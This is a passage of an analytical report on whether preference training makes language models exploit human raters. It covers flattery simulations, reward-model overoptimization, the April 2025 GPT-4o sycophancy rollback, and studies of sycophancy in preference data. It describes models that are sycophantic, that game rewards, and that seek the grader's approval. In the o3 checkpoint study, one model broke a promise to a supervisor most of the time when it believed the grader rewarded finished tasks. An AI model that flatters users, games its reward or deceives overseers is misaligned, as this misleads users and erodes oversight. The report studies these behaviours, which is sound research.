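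The calculation assumes that training reaches the best policy in every round. Real training only approximates it, as Shapira and colleagues note, so a real round may move the model less. The calculation also assumes that the model flatters 10 percent of the time on every prompt. If the model always flatters on one prompt in ten and never on the others, the average is still 10 percent, but training has nothing to amplify.

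### When raters notice

Suppose the raters notice the flattery after the second round, when it has reached 20 percent, and begin to prefer plain answers 60 to 40. If the company trains its next reward model only on the new labels, each further round divides the odds of flattery by 1.5. Its share falls to 14 percent, then 10, then 7, which is lower than where it started.

But a company may not want to throw away labels it has paid for. If it pools equal numbers of labels from every round, the two early batches outweigh the new one in round three, and flattery keeps rising. The old and new labels cancel out in round four, and flattery begins to fall only in round five.

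| After round | Raters never notice | Raters notice, new labels only | Raters notice, all labels pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 22% |
| 4 | 36% | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | 46% | 7% | 21% |

For flattery to fall, raters also have to start disliking it. If they became indifferent to it after round two, the new labels would show no gap between responses with and without it, and flattery would stay at 20 percent.

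New labels can help sooner when the trick is more common. Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can shift the relative scores of the two types. If 1 percent of answers flatter the user, about 2 percent of randomly drawn pairs contain one answer of each type. If 20 percent do, 32 percent of pairs are mixed. The reward model's score for a rare trick is therefore based on few labels and may be badly wrong, but training that makes the trick more common also produces the comparisons needed to correct the score.

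This correction works best on tricks that people can recognize. A rater who has read the same compliment 50 times will probably grow tired of it, and users can notice too, as they did with a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. An invented statistic looks different in every answer, and a rater who misses one has no particular reason to suspect the next. Repeated rounds should therefore remove the tricks that raters can detect and leave the others. Raters' preferences may also change for the worse, for instance if months of strain make them fonder of comforting answers.

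### What developers have documented

In its 2022 research on helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic reported updating its reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. Meta trained successive versions of Llama 2's chat model for its 2023 release, and in 2024 it reported training Llama 3 in six rounds. These reports show that both companies have trained in rounds, but they do not establish what either does now.

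*Deep Reinforcement Learning* says repeated rounds are still normal practice, but the number of rounds used to train the current models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is unknown. Reusing one judge for several models, as NVIDIA does, is different because the judge's bias does not build up from model to model the way it does over five rounds, unless developers also train the new model on the old one's answers.

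The number of rounds is a poor measure of total optimization pressure, because six long rounds could easily exert more pressure than 13 short ones. At β = 1, a constant 60–40 preference for flattery would raise it from 10 to 96 percent in 13 weekly updates. But a developer that updates weekly probably changes the model much less each time, and its raters' preferences may change.

### Optimizing too hard against one reward model

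Training for longer against a single reward model risks overoptimization, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized harder against a small model, that model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

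In Wu's experiment, an extreme case, a model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model picked the best from samples of increasing size. When half of the reward model's training labels were wrong, its picks scored no better than random ones on a second reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The first model's own scores still rose steadily as the samples grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

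Neither experiment measures rater exploitation. Both use a reward model as the standard of quality, so a policy that learned to fool people in a way this standard also rewards would appear to have improved. The experiments concern the gap between what raters would approve and what the reward model scores highly, and they don't test whether the raters are right.

New labels can narrow that gap. Once the policy has found answers that score higher than they deserve, raters reject them, and the next reward model learns to score them lower. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this in a simulation. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the standard, though the gains also shrank. With human raters, a reward model that better matches their judgments also learns the mistakes they share. Repeated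 rounds can therefore make a production model better than a laboratory model at avoiding nonsense that nobody would approve, but worse at avoiding errors that most raters accept.

Training the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Rafailov and colleagues that found similar overoptimization in such methods.

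### When the first round points the wrong way

A single run can even change behavior in the opposite direction from repeated rounds. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimization, false agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can matter more than the average.

Suppose every correcting answer scores 0. Of the agreeing answers, 95 percent are clumsy and score −1, while 5 percent are charming and score 2. The average agreeing answer scores −0.85, so raters seem to dislike agreement. If agreeing answers start as 10 percent of all answers, one round of training with β = 1 lowers their share to 7 percent. A second round with the same reward raises it to 24 percent, and a third to 69 percent.

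The first round reduces the number of clumsy answers, which hides an increase in the charming ones from 0.5 percent to almost 4 percent of all answers. Researchers who ended a laboratory study there and counted only agreement would conclude that training had made the model more truthful. They would have seen the increase if they had counted the most persuasive answers separately.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. In this example, the first round needs no penalty because agreement falls anyway, but the second needs a penalty of about 1.4 points. A company that calculated the penalty only in the first round would therefore apply none in the second, when agreement would rise. The method also requires a detector that recognizes agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's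 mistakes. The researchers derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that when two answers have almost the same value, a tiny change in reward can suddenly switch the best policy from always giving one to always giving the other. Xu proves that the switch becomes gradual if training also rewards variety in the model's answers, though this makes the answers more random.

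The usual penalty on moving away from the starting model smooths the change in a similar way. If flattery scores only 0.01 higher, one round at β = 1 raises its share from 10 percent to 10.1 percent, whereas training without a penalty would eventually raise it to 100 percent. Starting each round from the latest model gradually loosens the penalty, but flattery would still need about 440 rounds to reach 90 percent, compared with 11 under the 60–40 preference.

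Xu's theory is therefore more useful for understanding weakly restrained training than for understanding a few cautious rounds. Xu also presents Wen and colleagues' result as an example of such a jump, but the faults in that study's reward models are a simpler explanation for the result on the reading task.

### Bias from a correct reward

Better raters would not remove every pressure toward flattery. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows how training can spread a trait that the reward does not target. It derives the change in a trait's average level from one training step to the next. When the trait is a fixed property of the answer, this change equals the covariance between the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability and how strongly the answer shows the trait.

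In the flattery example, the first round multiplies the probability of flattering answers by about 1.43 and that of the others by 0.95. The covariance is 0.043, which equals the rise in the share of flattering answers from 10 to 14.3 percent. The same equation, called the Price equation, describes how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population. It holds whatever the reason for the higher probability, so a trait can spread merely because it tends to occur in answers rewarded for something else.

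Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 500 million parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from another person, and was rewarded only for choosing the correct option. In separate runs, the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. Each run had 100 updates, each using 16 new questions and eight answers per question.

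To measure deference, the researchers gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the answer. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The reward contained no rater error. With four options, guessing is right 25 percent of the time, so following a suggestion that is right half the time doubles the expected reward.

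Deferring to the user helped this small model more than it would help a large one. The small model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not write out the calculation, and a model that can already do the arithmetic gains little from a suggestion. But the same incentive can exist in production when a question is hard for the model and the user is usually right. Even if a company replaced its raters with a perfect answer key, it could still train the model to agree with the customer about the coat if most customers in the training data had done their sums correctly.

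The run was also very short, with 1,600 questions in total compared with 8,525 in Wen and colleagues' reading run. A laboratory can produce a strong bias without many rounds if the shortcut works often enough and the model has few better options.

### Learning what the grader wants

The model described so far only repeats the kinds of answers that scored well. A model might instead learn to work out what its grader will reward and produce that, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards helpful behavior, a model seeking the grader's approval behaves just like one that is trying to help.

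Højmark and colleagues distinguished reward-seeking from helpfulness by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A reward-seeking model should use whichever style it believes the grader prefers. The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a helpful model that learned only of the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users shared it.

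They applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. This trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

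In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described a grader that rewarded either finished tasks or honesty, and described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the other.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
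|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Testing only the early checkpoint would have shown a modest effect and missed the change later in the run. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, including that later checkpoints learn the documents better, but none adequately explained the change. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result.

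The o3 run is much closer to production than a short academic run, but the grader in the invented documents was an automatic program, not a person. The result is therefore direct evidence about what long training can do, but only indirect evidence about human raters. These checkpoints also had no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback might be most aware of its grader in conversations, but they tested only coding and related agent tasks.

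The effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues compared two open-weight models with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the o3 effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This was a course project on one model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking.

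### Varied training

Differences in task variety during training might explain why some models become reward-seeking and others don't. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that spreading the same amount of computing power over more varied tasks favors strategies that work on all of them, such as finding out what earns reward.

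As a simplified example, suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and every update on which a strategy succeeds multiplies its odds by 1.01. A trick that works on only one task starts with odds of 1 to 100, while the general strategy of working out what the grader wants starts with odds of 1 to 10,000. If all the updates use that one task, both strategies' odds grow by the same factor, so the trick's odds stay 100 times higher. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 tasks, the trick succeeds on only ten updates and its odds hardly grow. The general strategy still succeeds on all 1,000, and its odds end up about 190 times higher than the trick's.

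*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying variety by a roughly constant factor to compensate. This is a hypothesis about idealized training, and real tasks differ in ways the model leaves out. Varied tasks can also favor real competence, which, like reward-seeking, works across all of them.

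Laboratory studies of raters are at the narrow end of this range. Wen and colleagues trained each policy on a single task, and the policies learned tricks suited to that task, such as quoting invented statistics or writing programs that were hard to read. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super in 21 environments in just one stage of its training. If the prediction is right, models with such varied training are less likely to rely on a trick that suits one task and more likely to adapt to whoever is judging them.

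In the flattery calculation, raters who notice the compliments and turn against them push the model back toward plain answers. But a model that had learned to optimize for approval might drop the compliments just as quickly and substitute something else its raters liked, such as confident citations they had no time to check. The drop in flattery would then be poor evidence that the model had become more truthful.

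## Checking laboratory predictions against deployed models

Laboratory researchers can train a model twice and change one condition between the runs. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model, so they have to test laboratory findings against released models and published data. The test is fair only if they make their predictions before they look at the evidence, because in hindsight almost any fault in a chatbot can look as if the raters caused it.

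If training exploits raters in production, four signs should appear, but each could also have other causes.

| Expected sign | Other possible causes | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Raters approve answers that turn out to be wrong | Scattered slips, or guidelines that put helpfulness above accuracy | Many raters approving the same kind of error |
| Preference labels favor agreement with the user | The user is usually right | The same lean when the user is wrong |
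| The trained model flatters users | It already did so before preference training, or learned it from another model | Tests before and after each stage of training |
| Approval rises faster than accuracy | Answers improved in other ways, such as clarity | Approval of wrong answers alone, before and after training |

The last sign, which Wen and colleagues measured, is the most direct. It is also the hardest to find outside a laboratory, because it requires new human judgments, gold labels and access to the model as it was before preference training.

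### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

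OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice from the week of the withdrawal, gives the cause as too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gives more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

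Changing the weights of the training signals can favor flattery even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 below a plain one, and users' reactions score it 0.6 above. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight and users' reactions have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower overall. If the weights are equal, it scores 0.1 higher.

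Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Expert testers did not explicitly flag it either, though some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". User approval was both part of the reward in training and a reason to release the model, so the release test shared a weakness with the training.

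This is strong evidence about user feedback because OpenAI could inspect its own training and was admitting an embarrassing mistake. Still, it called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a training run with only the thumbs signal removed. It is also unclear how new that signal was, since the short notice describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of shaping the model, while the longer account presents the reward signal as an addition in this update.

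The case is much weaker evidence about paid raters. OpenAI did not disclose what its primary signal consisted of. If it came largely from paid raters' labels, those labels were restraining the flattery. If it came from AI judges or automatic checks, the case has little to do with paid raters. In their reanalysis, Chandna and colleagues accept that production models have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on user feedback, which they also consider importantly different from annotator feedback.

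### Errors in answers rated flawless

Better evidence about paid raters comes from ChatGPT's training data. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in code. The researchers ran it on a large part of the ChatGPT data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6 percent of the answers that the first had called flawless.

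The 24 percent figure is the share of flagged answers with confirmed serious problems, not the share of all answers rated flawless. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers rated flawless, the confirmed problems would amount to 6 percent of the total, the same share that second raters found without help. If it flagged half, they would amount to 12 percent. Some of the confirmed problems may also be false alarms, since CriticGPT invented faults more often than human reviewers did and there were no gold labels to check against. But even the 6 percent that second raters found suggests that production raters sometimes approve answers with serious faults.

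The same study shows that raters can miss errors even when they take much longer. Experienced contractors from the pool that had helped train ChatGPT reviewed programs in which other contractors had inserted bugs. They took a median of about 50 minutes per program, five times as long as Wen and colleagues allowed, and could run the code and consult manuals. AI critics still caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors missed bugs mainly because their reviews were too short, and then because they lacked some specialist knowledge and the bugs were hard to find. The bugs were subtler than most natural errors because the people who inserted them had tried to make them hard for an AI critic to find. Still, the ten-minute limit is probably not the only reason the programmers in Wen and colleagues' laboratory study missed so much.

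These findings support the first link in rater exploitation, that raters miss errors. They are not evidence for the second link, that training amplifies these errors, because the study did not establish whether the missed errors followed a pattern or whether ChatGPT had learned to produce more of them. McAleese and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that catching more errors in the labels would lead to a better model. Testing this properly would have required running the whole training process with and without critics, which was too expensive. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics might remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones.

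### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Researchers have studied agreement with the user more than any other pattern. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and calculated how well each feature predicted the crowd worker's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But the effect of any single feature was small, at most about six percentage points, and workers were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

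Researchers showed crowd workers two replies to a user who believed a misconception. One reply corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other endorsed it persuasively. The workers, who had no internet access, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts.

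*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study at Meta, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement on a larger scale. An AI grader judged whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer endorsed them. The study used Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which contains comparisons by annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

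| Comparisons | Anthropic's crowd workers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore seems to be a preference for answers that are right to agree. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions and the preference for agreement is strongest on invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward flattery more when they judge answers to their own prompts, but does not confirm it, because the collections also differ in their questions and models, and Anthropic asked its workers to choose as if they had written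 the requests.

A different problem in studies of personal advice is deciding what counts as an error. *ELEPHANT* (2025) covers 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. A critique in *FIGS* (2026) points out that these scores count warmth as sycophancy. If two answers give the same sound advice, a rater who chooses the kinder one has not made an error.

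### Where sycophancy enters training

Sharma and colleagues also studied amplification in a commercial model, because they had access to the reward model and training run behind Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic had trained that reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback on a text came to depend more on whether the user liked it, and the model more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, repetition of users' mistakes became less common. The effect of a reward model thus depends on how developers optimize against it and on the model they start with. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the raters' choices used in reinforcement learning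 cannot explain all of its sycophancy.

Studies of open models also find sycophancy early in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small models after each training stage, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models' scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

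Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that different kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. Even models with no fine-tuning shifted their answers toward a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable person's. These models largely kept their earlier answers when a user merely objected, but every model with further training gave way more often.

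These results weaken the case for blaming raters, but they are not a direct test of paid raters, because two of the three model families that Yang, Zehr and colleagues studied, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, learned from preference pairs that AI models had produced or judged. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training on such pairs increased how often OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure, from 12 to 32 percent.

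In nearly half of the OLMo 3 pairs, the answer labeled as preferred came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer. A model trained on these pairs alone abandoned correct answers 35 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent when the labels were reversed. The researchers found no visible examples in the data of a model wrongly giving in to a user. A model can therefore become more sycophantic during preference training even if no rater rewarded flattery.

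Raters may still have influenced these open models indirectly. Yang, Zehr and colleagues point out that frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples.

AI judges can introduce sycophancy through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 such rubrics, one at a time, agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often on average than when trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The researchers had selected values likely to cause this, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't show that it is common.

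Sycophancy can also increase after training. In tests of 14 models, putting a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more than the same model does in a test without memory. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent, so results from one released model don't reliably predict results from others.

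### Public voting arenas

Chatbot Arena falls between the laboratory and production. Its voters are real users with their own questions, and developers can repeatedly adapt their models to the votes. But the voters are unpaid and work without guidelines or quality control.

The competition gives developers a strong reason to optimize for approval. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and some developers could retract scores they did not like. Under the assumptions used earlier for ten release candidates, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in both real quality and persuasiveness. But if the scores differed only by chance, picking the highest would raise the published score without exploiting anyone.

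Training on the arena's data has a larger effect. The same study estimates that even limited additional data can improve results on a test of similar prompts by up to 112 percent, which the researchers describe as overfitting to the arena. Developers can therefore train models to suit a particular set of voters, but some of the gain may come from learning which questions those voters ask and which formats they find useful. Without gold labels for the votes, we can't tell how much comes from fooling the voters.

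*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. Arena users tended to favor answers that agreed with invalid moral claims, which gives this some support. But they also favored answers that endorsed valid factual claims, so the answers they vote for are often both persuasive and correct.

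### Predictions with and without a match

| Laboratory prediction | Evidence from production or public use | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Raters approve seriously flawed answers | ChatGPT training data rated flawless | Yes |
| People favor agreement even when the user is wrong | Clear in Arena votes, but weak or absent for paid raters on invalid moral claims | Mainly for users |
| Optimizing for approval increases flattery | GPT-4o after the added user signal, and some measures for Claude 2 | Good for user feedback, mixed for paid raters |
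| Training makes wrong answers more likely to get past paid raters | No before-and-after measurement for a released model | None |
| Training produces more convincing false evidence and less readable wrong programs | No comparable evidence from a released model | None |

The lack of matching cases in deployed models is not strong evidence against the laboratory findings, because the errors are hard to see. Users recognized GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend, but readers who believe a false statistic won't complain about it and may even give the answer a thumbs-up. Someone who later discovers the mistake will probably take it for an ordinary error, since they can't tell from a single wrong answer whether training made such answers more persuasive.

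Suppose we initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a released model exploits a particular weakness in human raters. If the weakness is a taste for flattery, and the public would notice the problem 80 percent of the time, hearing no reports of it should lower our estimate to about 17 percent. The estimate should fall only to about 47 percent if the weakness is a failure to check statistics, and someone would notice the problem and trace it to training only 10 percent of the time.

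## Judging whether a laboratory result is too high or too low

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points after training. A company could argue that the rise would be smaller in its own pipeline, and a critic that it would be larger. Each would have good evidence for some premises and little for others. Even a true premise may not support the conclusion they draw from it, so the tables below judge premises and conclusions separately. "Documented" means that published evidence supports the point directly, "plausible" that the evidence is indirect, and "unsupported" that there is no real evidence.

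### The argument that laboratories overstate the effect

A production model will probably learn to exploit its raters less than a laboratory model does. Researchers choose tasks near the limit of what raters can check, so that raters make enough mistakes to measure. If the training setup is small or faulty, the model has few ways to earn more reward except by becoming more persuasive. Commercial developers have reviewers, experts, research tools and automatic checks that laboratories lack, and they collect new labels and notice when a model goes wrong.

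| Premise | Is it true? | Does it make the production effect smaller? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks are unusually hard to check | Documented | Plausible for easy questions, unsupported for open ones |
| Laboratory training rewards little except persuasion | Documented for most reading questions, doubtful for programming | Plausible |
| Production adds review, experts, tools and automatic checks | Documented for some pipelines | Plausible for ordinary errors, unsupported for persuasive ones |
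| Developers refresh labels and notice failures | Documented for some past models | Plausible for visible habits such as flattery, unsupported for hidden errors |

Chandna and colleagues argue mainly from the second premise that Wen and colleagues' effects are probably much too large. Their case is strong for the reading task but weaker for programming, where the main suspected cause is the reward from two easy tests.

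In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small model on 250 short Python problems to see how weak tests affect training. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the usual tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about 105 extra tests. The usual tests inflated the reward by roughly 8 points. An audit of the 2,821 programs that passed the usual tests but failed the extra ones confirmed that about 48 percent were wrong. Yet after training, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points in correctness on new problems. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training either, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

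A model trained against a weak test therefore does not always learn to exploit it. This somewhat supports the view that Wen and colleagues' programming effect depended on their setup. But Zhang recruited no raters, so the study would have missed it if wrong programs became more convincing but not more common. The training also lasted only 400 steps, and the problems were easier than those in Wen and colleagues' study, so the model had more chances to earn its reward by writing correct programs.

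The third premise depends on whether the added checks catch different errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that when answers have to pass several checks in a row, shared blind spots limit how reliable the surviving answers can become. Suppose each check misses half of all wrong answers. Five independent checks would let only 3 percent of them through. Now suppose the wrong answers are split evenly between clumsy ones, of which each check misses 10 percent, and polished ones, of which each check misses 90 percent. Each check still misses half of the wrong answers on average, but five checks together let 30 percent through, almost all of them polished. A company that judges its protection by the number of checks will overestimate it if training has made the model's errors more polished.

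### The argument that laboratories understate the effect

Production models probably exploit their raters more than laboratory models do. Laboratory raters are screened and earn more when they are right, whereas production raters may have less time, and their pay may depend on agreeing with others. Production models are also stronger and train for longer, so their errors should be harder to spot. Most of their tasks have no answer key that could expose those errors, and developers who inspect a sample of answers can be misled in the same way as raters.

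| Premise | Is it true? | Does it make the production effect larger? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory raters are screened and paid to be right | Documented for Wen and colleagues | Uncertain, because screening can also enlarge the measured rise |
| Production raters have less time | Documented for some projects, but not for labels that trained a known model | Plausible |
| Production raters are paid to agree | Plausible for some vendors, unsupported as a general claim | Plausible |
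| Production models are stronger and train longer | Documented | Plausible, with a strong opposing effect |
| Most tasks have no answer key | Documented for general-purpose preference data | Unsupported |
| Developers who inspect samples can be misled | Plausible | Plausible |

Wen and colleagues paid their raters for accuracy. Those doing the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programmers who gave a verdict with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was incorrect. Few commercial raters whose terms are public have such a direct reason to find errors.

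Careful raters should have a lower false positive rate, but training can raise that rate more among them, because people who already accept nearly everything leave a model little room to become more persuasive. Suppose that screening removes five of fifteen raters. The ten who remain accept 30 percent of wrong answers before training and 48 percent after it, a rise of 18 points. The five who were removed would have accepted 90 percent before and 92 percent after. With all fifteen people, the rate would have gone from 50 to about 63 percent, a rise of about 13 points.

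Companies do not all select raters by agreement, so a report cannot assume that commercial raters were chosen this way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's InstructGPT project with Anthropic's 2022 research. Anthropic banned a few people who gave very poor data, but did not otherwise filter its workers by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. These two cases do not establish what either company does now.

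Some indirect evidence suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), AI checkers rejected far fewer of the stronger models' wrong solutions than of the weaker models'. Weaker models contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while stronger ones carried an early mistake consistently through a well-organized solution. People might be misled in the same way, but the study did not test them. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so it can more often earn approval by being right, as the repaired reading model did when its accuracy rose to 72 percent.

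*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often has no correct label. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the situation, especially when a question concerns values. That could give a model's presentation more influence over them. But the lack of an answer key mainly makes the effect in production harder to measure, and there is no evidence yet that it makes the effect larger.

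Wen and colleagues argue that developers might overlook the problem because they are human too and spot checks can fool them, but the study did not test this on developers. The argument fits the finding that OpenAI's contractors missed planted bugs even when they took 50 minutes per program. Unlike a hurried rater, developers can also run full tests or pay for gold labels, but they have to suspect a problem before spending money to look for it.

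### Conditions that work in both directions

Some conditions in commercial training can be used to argue either that a laboratory result is too high or that it is too low. Experts catch errors that other raters miss, but a company that employs experts also gives them harder questions. A company can instruct raters to check for false premises, or to put helpfulness above accuracy.

If production raters have research tools that laboratory raters lack, production labels may be better, though there is evidence on each side. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an experiment in which the same people labeled similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved a reward model's score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidance on each comparison, a search engine and strong language models, the gain was 3.2 points.

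People follow AI tools even when the tools are wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Those who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, with no reliable gain on the others. An AI tool that assists raters will help most with the errors it can detect. If the tool is related to the model being trained, it may not detect that model's most persuasive errors.

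The effect of an AI assistant also depends on what it shows the rater. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people checking facts relied too much on an assistant when it showed its verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Showing two opposing verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance. Knowing that a company gives its raters an AI assistant is therefore not enough to judge whether its false positive rate will be higher or lower than in a laboratory.

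Fresh labels also have mixed effects. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, training the reward model on the labels from all rounds together worked much better than the alternatives, but in the earlier flattery example, pooling old and new labels delayed the recovery. The results differ because the raters in the flattery example changed their minds, which made their old labels out of date, while the simulated labeler, a larger reward model, had the same preferences in every round. Even in the simulation, the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Policies that started each round from the previous round's model often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

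### Existence, direction and size

A laboratory result can support three claims, from weakest to strongest: that an effect can happen at all, that it goes in the same direction in production, and that it has a certain size there.

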